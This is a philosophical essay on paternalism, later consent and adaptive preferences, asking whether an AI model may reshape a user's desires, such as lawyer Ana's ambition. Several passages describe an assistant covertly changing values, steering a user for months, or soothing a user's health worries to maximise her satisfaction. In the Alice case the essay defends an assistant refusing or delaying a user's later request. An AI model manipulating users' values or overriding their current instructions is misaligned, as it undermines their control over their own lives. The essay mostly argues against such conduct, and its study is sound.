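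Dworkin considers an adult's later opinion once. A driver refuses to fasten his seat belt because it is a nuisance, but after a serious accident he would admit that the nuisance wasn't so bad. Dworkin points out that this is a prediction about how the driver will evaluate what happens to him, as well as about what will happen, and that people are more reluctant to allow interference when evaluations are in dispute. The assistant's prediction about Ana is almost entirely about her evaluation, since her chances of promotion stay much the same but how much she minds changes.

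Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, tests Dworkin's idea on Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds his ice cream until he eats his vegetables. The father has to decide at dinner, when nobody knows what Billy will think as an adult. If a bus kills Billy the following week, he will never approve, but his father still acted rightly. Husak concludes that the father is justified because the restriction is reasonable. It is minor, it serves Billy's health and will probably work, Billy is in a poor position to judge, and parents have a special duty to care for their children. Dworkin could reply that he offered only a limit on parents, but the example counts against the limit too, since a restriction can be right even if the child never approves of it.

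Rosemary Carter made later consent central to her defense of paternalism. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) starts from a person's right not to be interfered with and asks what could remove it. Her answer is based on actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) sets out her conditions. The person must either consent explicitly, before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards to consent if someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. The last condition would be easier for the assistant to meet, because Ana would never have to say anything. But in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) denies that consent is sufficient if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences.

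The thesis also makes consent, or the disposition to give it, a necessary condition, which seems too strict. John Stuart Mill imagined an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and, having no time to warn him, seizes him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that the man might condemn the rescue afterwards. His complaint would make it wrong to stop him again, but the first rescue was still justified if the official could not have known he would object. So the more interesting question is whether later consent can ever be sufficient.

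### Being glad and giving consent

Approval can mean several things, none of which is the same as consent. A person may be grateful to someone for what he did. She may welcome an event, meaning she is glad it happened, whoever caused it. Or she may endorse an act, meaning she judges by her own values that it was the right thing to do.

In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a man out and he misses his plane, which later explodes and kills everyone on board. The man is very glad he missed it, but the gang still wronged him, and he could reasonably demand compensation for the assault. Husak makes the same point with the example of a husband whose wife leaves him. He is heartbroken, then marries someone he loves more, and eventually thinks his first wife did him a favour. If their property settlement depended on whether he had agreed to the separation, she still couldn't claim that he had.

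Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, accepts the example of the plane but thinks it doesn't count against subsequent consent, which is consent given after the act it concerns. Gratitude, welcome and approval all involve wanting the thing in question, and consent doesn't. Someone can agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to her own. In Chwang's view, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up one's claim to compensation or one's right to press charges. He leaves open whether the person must also say so. A graduate student once cited a draft of his paper and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he didn't mind, and he told the student so. He regards this as a clear case of subsequent consent.

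By this standard the hoodlums' victim hasn't consented, because he still wants compensation. Ana could likewise love teaching and still be furious about how she came to love it. The partnership case assumes that she would approve of what the assistant did as well as the result, so we can suppose that she wouldn't mind. But Chwang notes that having no attitude is different from not minding, so if nobody ever tells Ana what happened, she hasn't consented. An assistant relying on his theory would therefore have to tell her what it did, whereas one relying on Carter's could keep quiet and point to what she would say if she knew.

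### Does later consent work like prior consent?

Chwang defends later consent by comparing it with prior consent, which everyone agrees can make an act permissible. He argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Since we don't reject prior consent because of these objections, he concludes, we shouldn't reject later consent either.

One objection is that nobody can consent to something that has already happened. Van De Veer finds it mysterious how a person's later consent could remove a right she had at the time, and wonders whether it requires causes that work backwards. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about not minding a past act, and that the same attitude gives prior consent its force. It is also not strange for a present permission to depend on the future, just as a bank lends someone money today because he will repay it later.

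Ana's attitude may be the same whether she consents before the change or after it, but the effect is different. If she consents beforehand, she never acquires a complaint, and she could have stopped the assistant by refusing. If she consents afterwards, she gives up a complaint she already has, just as a creditor who cancels a debt gives up money she was owed. The bank loan is a weak analogy because the bank agreed to risk not being repaid, and Ana hasn't agreed to anything.

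A second objection is that the approval may never come. Van De Veer points out that the person could die first, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck. Chwang answers that we can judge an act either by the facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but somebody tricks the surgeon into believing that the patient had agreed. If we judge by the facts, the surgeon operated without consent, so bad luck can defeat prior consent too. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who interfered with a person, reasonably expecting later approval, when that person died before giving it. The objection seems to work only if we judge later consent by the facts and prior consent by expectations.

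This is a good reply to the point about luck, but each way of judging has a problem. Suppose that an assistant's predictions of later consent are right 95% of the time, and it changes 100,000 users based on them. About 5,000 will never accept what it did. If we judge by whether people actually consent later, the assistant wronged those 5,000 and had no way of knowing which users they were. If we judge by whether it was justified in expecting consent, it wronged none of them, but then consent itself no longer gives permission. Chwang accepts this, and says that the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. But a surgeon who relies on prior consent expects that the patient has already decided, whereas with later consent only whoever makes the prediction has decided anything.

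Later approval can also rest on faulty memory. People tend to remember the past as better than it was, and adults sometimes dismiss what they suffered as children, so they may approve of things that were bad for them. Chwang replies that people are also too optimistic about the future, and consent to things without thinking about the drawbacks. He sees no reason to believe that nostalgia is more common than wishful thinking. Even if he is right, wishful thinking is easier to correct. A patient who was too optimistic about a treatment can stop it when it starts to hurt, but someone who remembers a finished treatment as better than it was can no longer stop it. People also have a motive to accept what they can't undo.

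The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what to do about someone who is grateful for an interference at first but regrets it later, after her values have changed again. Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an act. We shouldn't always go by the last thing someone said, since she may have refused while sober and agreed while drunk. He doesn't claim to know which opinion should count, but he reports Joel Feinberg's suggestion that we follow the most voluntary decision, perhaps favouring the earlier one if there is a tie. That tie-break would count against the assistant, since Ana is about equally rational before and after the change.

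Chwang shows that later consent is a coherent idea and that bad luck and bad memory don't refute it. But later consent is not equivalent to prior consent in the respect that matters most, because only prior consent lets a person control what happens to her.

### People who said no

Chwang has more trouble with refusals. His theory seems to imply that a man may have sex with a woman who refuses, if he can expect that she won't mind afterwards. Chwang questions whether the case is as clear as it looks, but he grants for the sake of argument that this would be rape. He explains why with a special rule that in sexual matters a refusal usually outweighs consent given at some other time. The same rule applies if she agreed yesterday and refuses today, so he thinks the case doesn't count against later consent in particular.

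Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, thinks refusals matter much more widely. Her main example is a 2013 video in which a woman called Jessica, about to swing into a canyon on a rope, begs her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He pushes her anyway. Jessica had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and she was glad afterwards that he had. Sun argues that he still wronged her. On Sun's account, Jessica's earlier permission was valid until she withdrew it on the cliff, but her later gladness never gave him permission. If Sun is right, even people who accept prior consent as a justification have no reason to accept later approval as one.

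Sun also describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether people will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. In another version, the patient wakes up upset and stops minding only after some years. Sun thinks Chwang's theory implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, and finds this implausible.

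Chwang could answer that the patient's clear refusal outweighs his later indifference, since he says a conscientious person should consider what someone thought beforehand as well as what they will think later. But if he applies this to cases about noses as well as sex, later consent can justify an act only when the person hasn't refused it.

Sun limits her argument to serious interference with people's bodies, and thinks different rules may apply to property. An ambition is neither a body nor property, but her point about timing still seems to apply. If a colleague reads Ana's diary and she later finds she doesn't mind, he still read it without her permission.

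### Predictable changes of value

We could stop appealing to consent and still think that a person's later values matter, because she will have to live by them. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, argues for a limited paternalism on this basis. He borrows the example of a woman who cares far more about her youth than about her old age, so she saves nothing and neglects her health. She may even know that she will regret this one day, and think it worth the regret. When she is old, she doesn't just wish that a gamble had paid off; she rejects the values she lived by.

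Davies thinks the usual objections to paternalism are much weaker here. It is normally arrogant to claim to know people's values better than they do, but she has no special insight into what she will value in forty years, and others may have noticed that most people like her change. Stopping her reduces her control over her life while she is young, but leaving her alone means she will have little control when she is old. Stopping her isn't disrespectful either, since nobody has to say her present values are mistaken. Davies would leave her alone if she were going to keep those values all her life. But she makes two conflicting judgements at different times, and he sees no reason why the earlier one should always take priority. He would let others take some of her earnings and hold them until she is old.

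He extends the argument to cases where the change is only likely, provided the expected harm is serious. He would not stop a woman from getting a tattoo that she may come to find crass, because the tattoo would hardly prevent her from living by any new values, and many people never regret their tattoos.

The argument is convincing about pensions, but it concerns changes that would happen anyway. The woman will grow old whatever anyone does, so someone who protects her savings is protecting a person who will exist with those needs and values. Ana, by contrast, will go on wanting partnership if the assistant does nothing, and will not become a contented teacher whose interests it has to protect. If the assistant changed what she wants, it would be creating the values it then claimed to respect.

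Suppose instead that lawyers in Ana's position nearly always lose interest in partnership by forty-five. Davies's argument might then give the assistant a reason to protect her later options, for instance by pressing her to keep in touch with the law school. But it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to make her lose interest sooner, because Davies would interfere with what the young woman does with her money, not with how much she cares about her youth.

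### Asking Ana first

Later consent is most plausible as a justification when nobody can ask the person beforehand, as in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. Chwang also hopes that it could justify medical research on emergency patients. The assistant doesn't have this excuse, because it talks to Ana most evenings and could have asked her beforehand.

A supporter of this view can still argue that Ana never refused and that the assistant's prediction was reliable. We can also assume that the assistant tells her everything afterwards and she doesn't mind. That may be enough to make the change permissible on Chwang's theory, but on Sun's it would only mean that Ana has chosen not to hold the change against the assistant. Sun seems closer to the truth, because the assistant decided something for Ana that she could have decided herself.

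Even a supporter who rejects Sun's argument has to address where Ana's approval comes from. Ana judges the assistant partly by values it gave her, while the official did nothing to change the values by which the man on the bridge judges his rescue.

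## Whether a change can be justified by the desires it creates

According to the circularity objection, approval produced by a change cannot justify that change. If it could, a manipulator could excuse almost anything by also making the person approve of it. For example, the friend who dissolved the pill in Arneson's coffee would only need a pill strong enough to make Arneson grateful for having been drugged secretly.

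### Two converts

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their wishes. In time, both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls thinks we still may not put them through it. Their later acceptance can't show that either conversion was an improvement, because each would be accepting the view the other used to hold. If a believer and an atheist were converted this way, a second round of treatment would presumably leave them just as content with their original beliefs.

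Rawls does give later acceptance a role. Someone who decides for a person who can't decide for herself must be able to argue that she will accept the decision once she recovers her reason. But Rawls also requires that her reason or will has evidently failed, and that the decision respects justice and follows her more permanent aims. If nobody knows those aims, the decision must provide things that people want whatever else they want. The assistant meets neither requirement, because Ana reasons well and partnership is one of her more permanent aims.

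*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) retells the case with a psychiatrist who is considering shock therapy that would replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs. He defends the treatment by saying she will be glad he did it. But if we ask why she will be glad, he can only say that he will have treated her. This explains where her approval will come from but doesn't give a reason for the treatment.

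Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our upbringing, our relationships and our bodies. If approval never counted when somebody else had caused it, a pianist's gratitude for the lessons she hated as a child would not count either. For Howard, it matters whether the treatment simply implants the patient's approval or she approves because of values she has developed since and can defend with independent reasons. Ana could presumably defend hers by saying that her students learn to think for themselves, which is a good reason to value teaching, no matter who first drew her attention to it.

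Chwang gives a similar reply to the charge that his defence of later consent would permit mind control. If brainwashing has reversed someone's opinion, he would give more weight to her earlier opinion. Children raised in a cult never had a contrary opinion, so for them he looks at how their approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's rational processes, whereas a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge still uses his own judgement to decide whether he minds. Chwang adds that brainwashing someone into consenting beforehand would be no better, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. He admits that he hasn't worked out which causes of approval are acceptable.

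The comparison with prior consent is less reassuring when the act changes a person's values. Tampering with prior consent is an exception, and we can usually describe what the person would have said without it. But any later approval of a change in values comes from someone whose values have already been changed, even if no brainwashing was used.

Independent reasons are also easy to find. Rawls's new atheist can give good arguments for atheism, and before the treatment he could have given good arguments for God's existence. If the assistant had left Ana alone, she could have explained equally well why partnership was worth the trouble. So her reasons show that her approval is sincere and intelligent, but not that the change was justified.

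Howard is also writing mainly about parents, who can't avoid shaping their children's values and have authority to decide for them. Her reply makes it plausible that a person's later approval helps justify changing their values, but not that anyone may change the values of an adult who objects.

### When being glad is evidence

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is sensible. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood.

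Harman thinks this was good reasoning because working was the better option, which explains both why she should work and why she would be glad she did. Her future gladness was evidence of a reason she already had. Her later preference also didn't depend on her choice, since if she had gone to the film, she would presumably have wished she had worked.

In her contrasting example, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, must decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. They can predict that without it he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose character, friendships and interests have been shaped by deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they refused the surgery, so they conclude that they should refuse it.

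Harman thinks the parents' later gladness would be entirely reasonable and wouldn't rest on false information. But they will prefer things as they are because they love the particular adult Stevie has become, and they don't yet love him in that way while he is a baby. Their later preference therefore gives them no reason to refuse the surgery now.

She rejects the tempting principle that if you know you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because we aim to believe what is true and the truth doesn't change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer does change, because we and the people we love change. A fourteen-year-old should wait to have a child, even though she can predict that if she conceives now she will adore the child and never wish him away.

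Harman lists four conditions that defeat this kind of reasoning, and says there may be others:

- The later gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would come from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for someone.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last condition matters most for Ana. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others call her laziness. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits. Harman argues that expecting to value them gives her no good reason to enlist. If Ana becomes a teacher who can't imagine caring about the promotion committee, the fact that she is glad she changed is equally poor evidence that she should have.

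### The disagreement about deafness

Harman also believes Stevie's parents should choose the implant. She thinks deafness limits a person's possibilities in important ways, and that what is unique to deaf life and culture doesn't make up for the loss. She calls this view controversial, but her main criticism of the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on it.

Howard doesn't share the belief that being deaf is worse. Stevie may find some goals harder to reach without the implant, but the lives open to him aren't necessarily worse than those it would have made possible. Some of the hardship comes from how society accommodates deaf people. She points out that many members of the Deaf community would reject Harman's comparison. So Howard thinks a mother who refuses the surgery may be making the right decision for a bad reason. She is equally critical of a mother who chooses the implant because Stevie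 will be glad of it, and she treats the right choice as an open question. The parents can't simply wait and ask him, because doctors generally think the implants work best before the age of three.

Howard also disagrees with Harman about method. If gladness that comes from a changed character never counted, parents couldn't appeal to it in many of the decisions where they most want to, such as those about piano lessons. She thinks the mistake is to consider the attitudes that only one choice would produce.

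### The clown and the two later selves

Howard's best example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling, who told it as a true story. An old clown of the Fratellini family explained on television in Paris why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that some people would now disapprove of this.

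Nobody believes the clown's father acted rightly, so the son's approval can't justify what he did. Howard points out that if the father had left the boy's legs alone, the son would have been glad of that decision too. She concludes that we must compare the person's attitudes in every relevant possible future, not just the one we are thinking of bringing about.

Ana's case has two options and two possible later selves. We supposed earlier that she would give the teaching life 9 after the change, and that without the change she would give it 3 and her current life 4. Suppose also that after the change she would give her current life 2. The first row of the table uses these scores, and the other rows vary them.

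| Pattern | Ana after the change | Ana left alone | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves of her own history | Change 9, no change 2 | Change 3, no change 4 | Nothing |
| Both prefer the change | Change 9, no change 2 | Change 6, no change 4 | The change |
| Both prefer no change | Change 3, no change 5 | Change 3, no change 4 | No change |

If Ana would approve of her own history whether or not she is changed, a rule that permits whatever she will later approve of supports changing her and leaving her alone equally. Adding up the scores would favour the change by 12 to 6, but stronger approval need not indicate a better choice. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad of the child than she would ever be of having prudently decided not to have him. An assistant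 could also improve its score by making Ana more enthusiastic.

The fact that Ana will be glad either way also doesn't show that both options are fine. Harman's fourteen-year-old will probably be glad whether she conceives now or waits, but it would still be unreasonable for her to conceive now. The attitudes of Ana's possible future selves don't favor either option, so the decision has to rest on something else.

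This pattern is common because people grow attached to the lives they have. It makes satisfaction surveys weak evidence. Suppose a developer changes what 1,000 users want, and 950 of them are glad it did. If 950 of 1,000 similar users whom it left alone are also glad it didn't change them, the survey gives the developer no reason to change what anyone wants.

If both the changed and the unchanged self prefer the change, the circularity objection no longer applies, because the change did not produce the unchanged self's approval. People who give up smoking are often glad they stopped and would have regretted carrying on. Howard thinks that reasonable gladness about one choice, together with reasonable regret about the alternative, can justify a decision. Harman, more cautiously, leaves open whether a person could be reasonably averse to the option that was in fact best, in which case even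 agreement between the two selves could mislead. Agreement also doesn't establish who may make the change, since a smoker may wish she had stopped years ago and still object to someone hypnotising her in her sleep.

If a person's earlier and later selves both prefer no change, nobody can justify the change by appealing to later approval. Parfit's addict, who always regrets starting on the drug, is an example. AI researchers have proposed a similar unanimity test for an AI system's policies.

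The clown's case fits the first row, because the son would be glad with or without broken legs. Howard breaks the tie by discounting the gladness he would feel with broken legs. The father breaks the boy's legs in order to narrow his options to clowning, so he can't rule out that his son's gladness would be an adaptive preference of the kind Elster described, a way of coping with what the boy had lost. Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that she is narrowing her son's options, so the mother's case stays undecided.

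This is a sensible way to treat the father, but comparing attitudes isn't enough to reach the verdict. A boy with sound legs also loses something, since he will never be a great Fratellini clown, and Howard has to judge that he loses less. That judgment is easy to make about broken legs but much harder to make about careers. Howard's test counts somewhat against the assistant, because the assistant would be fitting Ana's desires to what her firm is willing to give her.

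### Better off as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that they should make people better off "as judged by themselves", works only in some of these patterns, as Sunstein (2017) accepts in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. If a nudge helps someone get what she already clearly wants, as a signpost does, or overcome a problem of self-control, she can judge it by a desire that it didn't create. But sometimes people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or would judge a nudge by preferences that it gave them. Sunstein says that the standard then doesn't identify a single solution.

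Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the example of Mary, whose default health plan, Bronze, costs less and covers less than the Silver and Gold plans. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If she would have been just as content with Gold as her default, her contentment is no reason to choose either default for her.

Little is at stake if Mary can switch plans next year, but Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing choices, where people might be happy with whatever they chose. They suggest we might settle such cases by asking which choice gives people more welfare, though they recognise serious doubts about whether the lives can be compared. Voorhoeve's argument against satisfaction measures adds to those doubts. His list of goods would avoid the problem, but someone other than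 the chooser would have to draw it up, and the appeal of the "as judged by themselves" standard was that it let the chooser judge.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to replace the standard because of cases like these. The man in Pettigrew's adoption example would also have been glad to remain childless, so his case fits the first row of the table.

### Improvements that run in a circle

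A related problem in economics is that a person whose preferences change with her circumstances might make a series of changes, each an improvement by her preferences at the time, and end up where she started. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. He would accept every offer to switch, but it would be hard to say that he had gained anything.

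Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proves that such circles are impossible if preferences are adaptive and meet the technical conditions of continuity, non-satiation and regularity. He also proves the converse, that preferences must be adaptive if improvements never run in a circle. His *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?* describes adaptive preferences as ones that adapt to past consumption, so that people often value what they have above the alternatives, which is not what Elster meant by the word. Roughly, if someone with adaptive preferences would willingly switch to a new thing, getting used to it won't make her want to switch back, whereas it does make Milo want to switch back.

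When preferences are adaptive in this sense, there is a fixed scale on which one position is higher than another if a person can move from the lower to the higher by steps she prefers at the time. Economists can then speak of progress even though tastes change.

This result is not a good defence of the assistant. Ana doesn't want to exchange partnership for teaching, so changing her all at once isn't an improvement by her present preferences. But she might welcome each of many small steps, such as one more Friday with the juniors and then an evening course, and end up with a life she would have refused at the start. The theorem shows that these steps can't lead her back to where she began, but not that the life she reaches is a good one. Nobody who took Arneson's pill would want to go back either. People who value what they have above the alternatives will tend to approve of their own histories,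 and that pattern of approval can't settle whether a change was justified.

Von Weizsäcker doesn't treat the result as a licence to influence people. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he argues that people's influence on one another's preferences and values needs its own legitimation, which he looks for in deliberative democracy. The assistant's influence on Ana also needs its own legitimation.

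### The earlier self's veto

Even if Ana's later approval can't justify the change, her earlier values may not settle whether it is good, because they have causes too. Her law school ranked its students, and the partners who trained her praised associates who wanted to be like them. The firm may even have encouraged her ambition deliberately, because ambitious associates work late. If we discount her later love of teaching because the assistant produced it, we should also ask why her earlier desire to become a partner counts when the firm produced that.

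Judging the change by Ana's even earlier desires doesn't solve the problem. At twenty, she might have been appalled by the hours she now works, but her parents and teachers had already shaped her values by then. At eight, she may have wanted to be a vet. If a person's earliest desires always took priority, nobody could justify the changes in desire that come with growing up.

Ana's wish not to change is therefore no better evidence of which life is good for her than her later gladness would be. The circularity objection defeats one argument for the change, but it doesn't show that her present values are right. Likewise, the fact that Mina already lacks interest in schooling doesn't make that preference wise.

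One reason still to give the present Ana a veto is that she is the only one of these selves who exists when someone has to decide. The contented teacher and the Ana whom the assistant left alone are both predictions, and whoever makes the predictions can choose which to emphasise. The present Ana can answer for herself and ask what the predictions are based on. Her veto, like Mina's, depends on her present ability to decide, not on where her values came from.

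In the partnership case we know only that Ana would approve after the change. We also need to know what she would think at fifty if the assistant had left her alone. If she would still be glad that nobody had tampered with her ambition, her approval after the change doesn't count in favour of it. If she would wish she had turned to teaching fifteen years earlier, the assistant has much better evidence, because the change didn't produce that wish. But in that case the assistant can also tell her now that most lawyers like her regret staying, and she can weigh that fact before anything about her has changed.

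## Whether a person can authorise a change in advance

Suppose Ana learns that most lawyers like her regret staying, and she asks her assistant to help her stop wanting partnership. The circularity objection doesn't apply, because she makes the request with the values she already has. She has also made the decision herself, which the assistant never let her do in the original case. But some requests are much harder to justify, and people change their minds halfway through or ask because someone has pushed them into it.

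### Four requests

The easiest case is a smoker who asks to lose her craving for cigarettes. She already thinks the craving is bad for her, and she will probably still think so after it has gone. A lecture handout from MIT suggests that someone who pays a hypnotist to stop him wanting cigarettes still acts of his own free will when he refuses one. But the assistant has to find out how much of an appetite the person wants to lose. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that people value some of their appetites as well as the things that satisfy them. Someone who never felt hungry and got her nourishment from tasteless capsules would have lost something worth having. A person who asks to stop craving snacks at midnight probably doesn't want to lose her hunger altogether.

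A man who thinks local politics is worth his time but finds it boring might ask an assistant to make him keen on it. This case is harder than the smoker's because the assistant has to create a desire rather than remove one. If he is wrong about local politics, his boredom is one of the few things that might lead him to notice, whereas the smoker's craving does not help her notice a mistake in that way. Once he enjoys the meetings, he will have less reason to ask whether they achieve anything.

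Ana's request to give up an ambition is an even harder case, because she still thinks partnership is worth having. The smoker doesn't value her craving and the man doesn't value his boredom, but some of Ana's values count against what she is asking for.

The hardest request is to become content with a bad situation. Suppose a warehouse worker's supervisor humiliates him daily, and he asks the assistant to help him stop minding. Unlike Ana, who would at least move on to something else, he would stay where he is, without the anger that might have led him to complain or leave, and his supervisor would benefit. The humiliation may also have convinced him that he can't expect better. The assistant could still help him sleep while he looks for another job. A person with an incurable illness can more reasonably ask for contentment, since her discontent wouldn't lead to a cure.

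### Whether second-order desires have authority

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the best-known reason to take such requests seriously. Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction but always gives in to it. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him to act. Frankfurt calls this last attitude a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug, so he can meaningfully claim that he takes the drug against his will.

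If this man asks an assistant to weaken his craving, the assistant would be helping him against a desire he is already fighting. If it refused out of respect for his desires, it would be respecting the one he disowns. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Nobody could cite the willing addict's second-order desires as permission to cure him.

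The argument fits the smoker's request well but the others less well. Frankfurt thinks a person must already have a desire before she can want it to move her to act. If the man who is bored by politics has no desire to take part, he has only a wish to acquire one, and that wish may authorise very little. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug to understand them, but never wants to take the drug. An assistant that gave him the craving and left the drug within reach would have badly misunderstood what he wanted.

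Ana may have conflicting second-order desires. She wishes she cared less about partnership, but she is also proud of being someone who doesn't give up. Frankfurt accepts that a person with such an unresolved conflict may have no second-order volition, which would leave the assistant none to act on. The assistant could also end the conflict in either direction. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on Frankfurt's theory, describes a hypothetical person who could use therapy to bring the desires she acts on into line with the desires she wants to act on. Ana could equally accept her ambition and stop wishing she had less of it.

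Watson's more basic objection is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't explain why it should win. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire's authority needs explaining too. Frankfurt had replied that a decisive commitment ends the series, which Watson considers arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later admitted his account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he then appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. This standard would be dangerous for an assistant, which could meet it by soothing any resistance Ana still felt.

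Watson would look to a person's values, by which he means the principles and ends she would defend in a cool and honest moment as part of a good life. On this account, the smoker's request has authority because she judges that her health matters more than cigarettes. This seems a better basis than the order of the desire, and the assistant can ask her about her values. Ana may only be expressing pain when she says at midnight that she wishes she didn't care, but she is making a judgement if she can explain the next morning why teaching would be a better use of twenty years.

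### Requests that someone else produced

A person may want to change only because others have made her ashamed of what she wants. Frankfurt doesn't restrict how people form their second-order volitions, and allows that they may do so capriciously. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that someone could apparently be brainwashed into endorsing a motive. Teaching notes from Pomona College have students think of someone who would be freer if she acted on the desires she wishes she didn't have. One example might be a girl whose brothers have mocked her interest in engines until she wants to be rid of it. Requests to change sexual orientation often raise the same problem.

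Some philosophers respond by adding conditions about how a person came to endorse her motives. The encyclopedia notes that it is hard to say which kinds of reasoning make an endorsement her own without assuming the autonomy that the conditions are meant to explain. An assistant can still ask the simpler question of whether she would want the change if the pressure stopped. If the girl would happily keep her interest if her family were kinder, she needs help with her brothers. The test can fail because old pressure may have lasting effects, but it catches the obvious cases.

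The assistant may also have caused the request. If it dwells on Ana's Friday afternoons for six months and she then asks to care less about partnership, her request is a result of the reshaping and can't authorise it. A developer could measure this effect. Suppose 20 in 1,000 ambitious associates ask for such help when their assistants never raise the subject, and 200 in 1,000 comparable associates ask when their assistants raise it often. Then the prompting caused about nine in ten of the requests in the second group.

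Some requests for a change still carry weight even if the assistant's steering prompted them, since many patients ask for a treatment only after a doctor mentions it. But six months of selective attention goes further than a single mention, because it changes how the person considers the option. An assistant that has already been steering someone should tell her so before it acts on her request, and preferably avoid the subject for some weeks to see whether she still asks.

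### Alice's two instructions

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

The main argument for obeying Alice's earlier instruction is that she gave it because she expected to give the later one. If the assistant gives way the first time she objects, the instruction is useless to her. Watson adds that some desires affect a person's judgement only while she has them. Alice thinks the food is worth having only while the craving lasts. If she has regretted every such order by the next morning, she probably hasn't changed her mind this time either.

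However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can govern herself at a given moment even while defying her earlier attempts to constrain herself. Alice ruled out all unhealthy food, but her health may have improved since then, or she may have decided that she would rather enjoy her food. She may also be at a birthday party, which she didn't have in mind when she made the rule. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system which judges everything by a person's initial desires can entrench them, even if she later has good reason to change her mind.

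The assistant can often tell a craving from a change of mind by waiting. It could remind Alice of what she said, wait an hour, and place the order if she still wants it. Ideally she would choose the delay when she gives the first instruction. A short refusal does her little harm if she can phone the restaurant herself, but it would be much more serious if the assistant controlled all her shopping.

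Carroll and colleagues also consider an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self. In this version, her later instruction shouldn't override her earlier one, because the assistant caused her to change her mind.

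Alice only asked the assistant to refuse her. If she had asked it to remove her taste for fast food, and it had succeeded, she would never have wanted to take the request back. So she can effectively withdraw a request to change what she wants only while the change is still under way.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is a document in which a psychiatric patient consents in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to admit her when she stops sleeping and starts spending wildly, even if she then refuses.

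The usual justification is that during the crisis she will lack mental capacity, meaning the ability to make decisions about her treatment. But according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a study of survey responses from UK service users, the main concern is how to be certain that capacity is impaired when doctors use a directive to intervene early. The sooner they act, the more harm they can prevent, but the more likely it is that she can still decide for herself. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that advocates usually want these contracts enforced when the patient is most likely legally competent. Alice is presumably competent when she orders a burger, and Ana would be competent if she changed her mind about partnership, so neither case fits the usual justification.

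Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). German law has no explicit provision for them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study in Germany, describes them as joint documents that the patient and a member of the treatment team sign. The patient can't revoke a directive in the circumstances she wrote it for.

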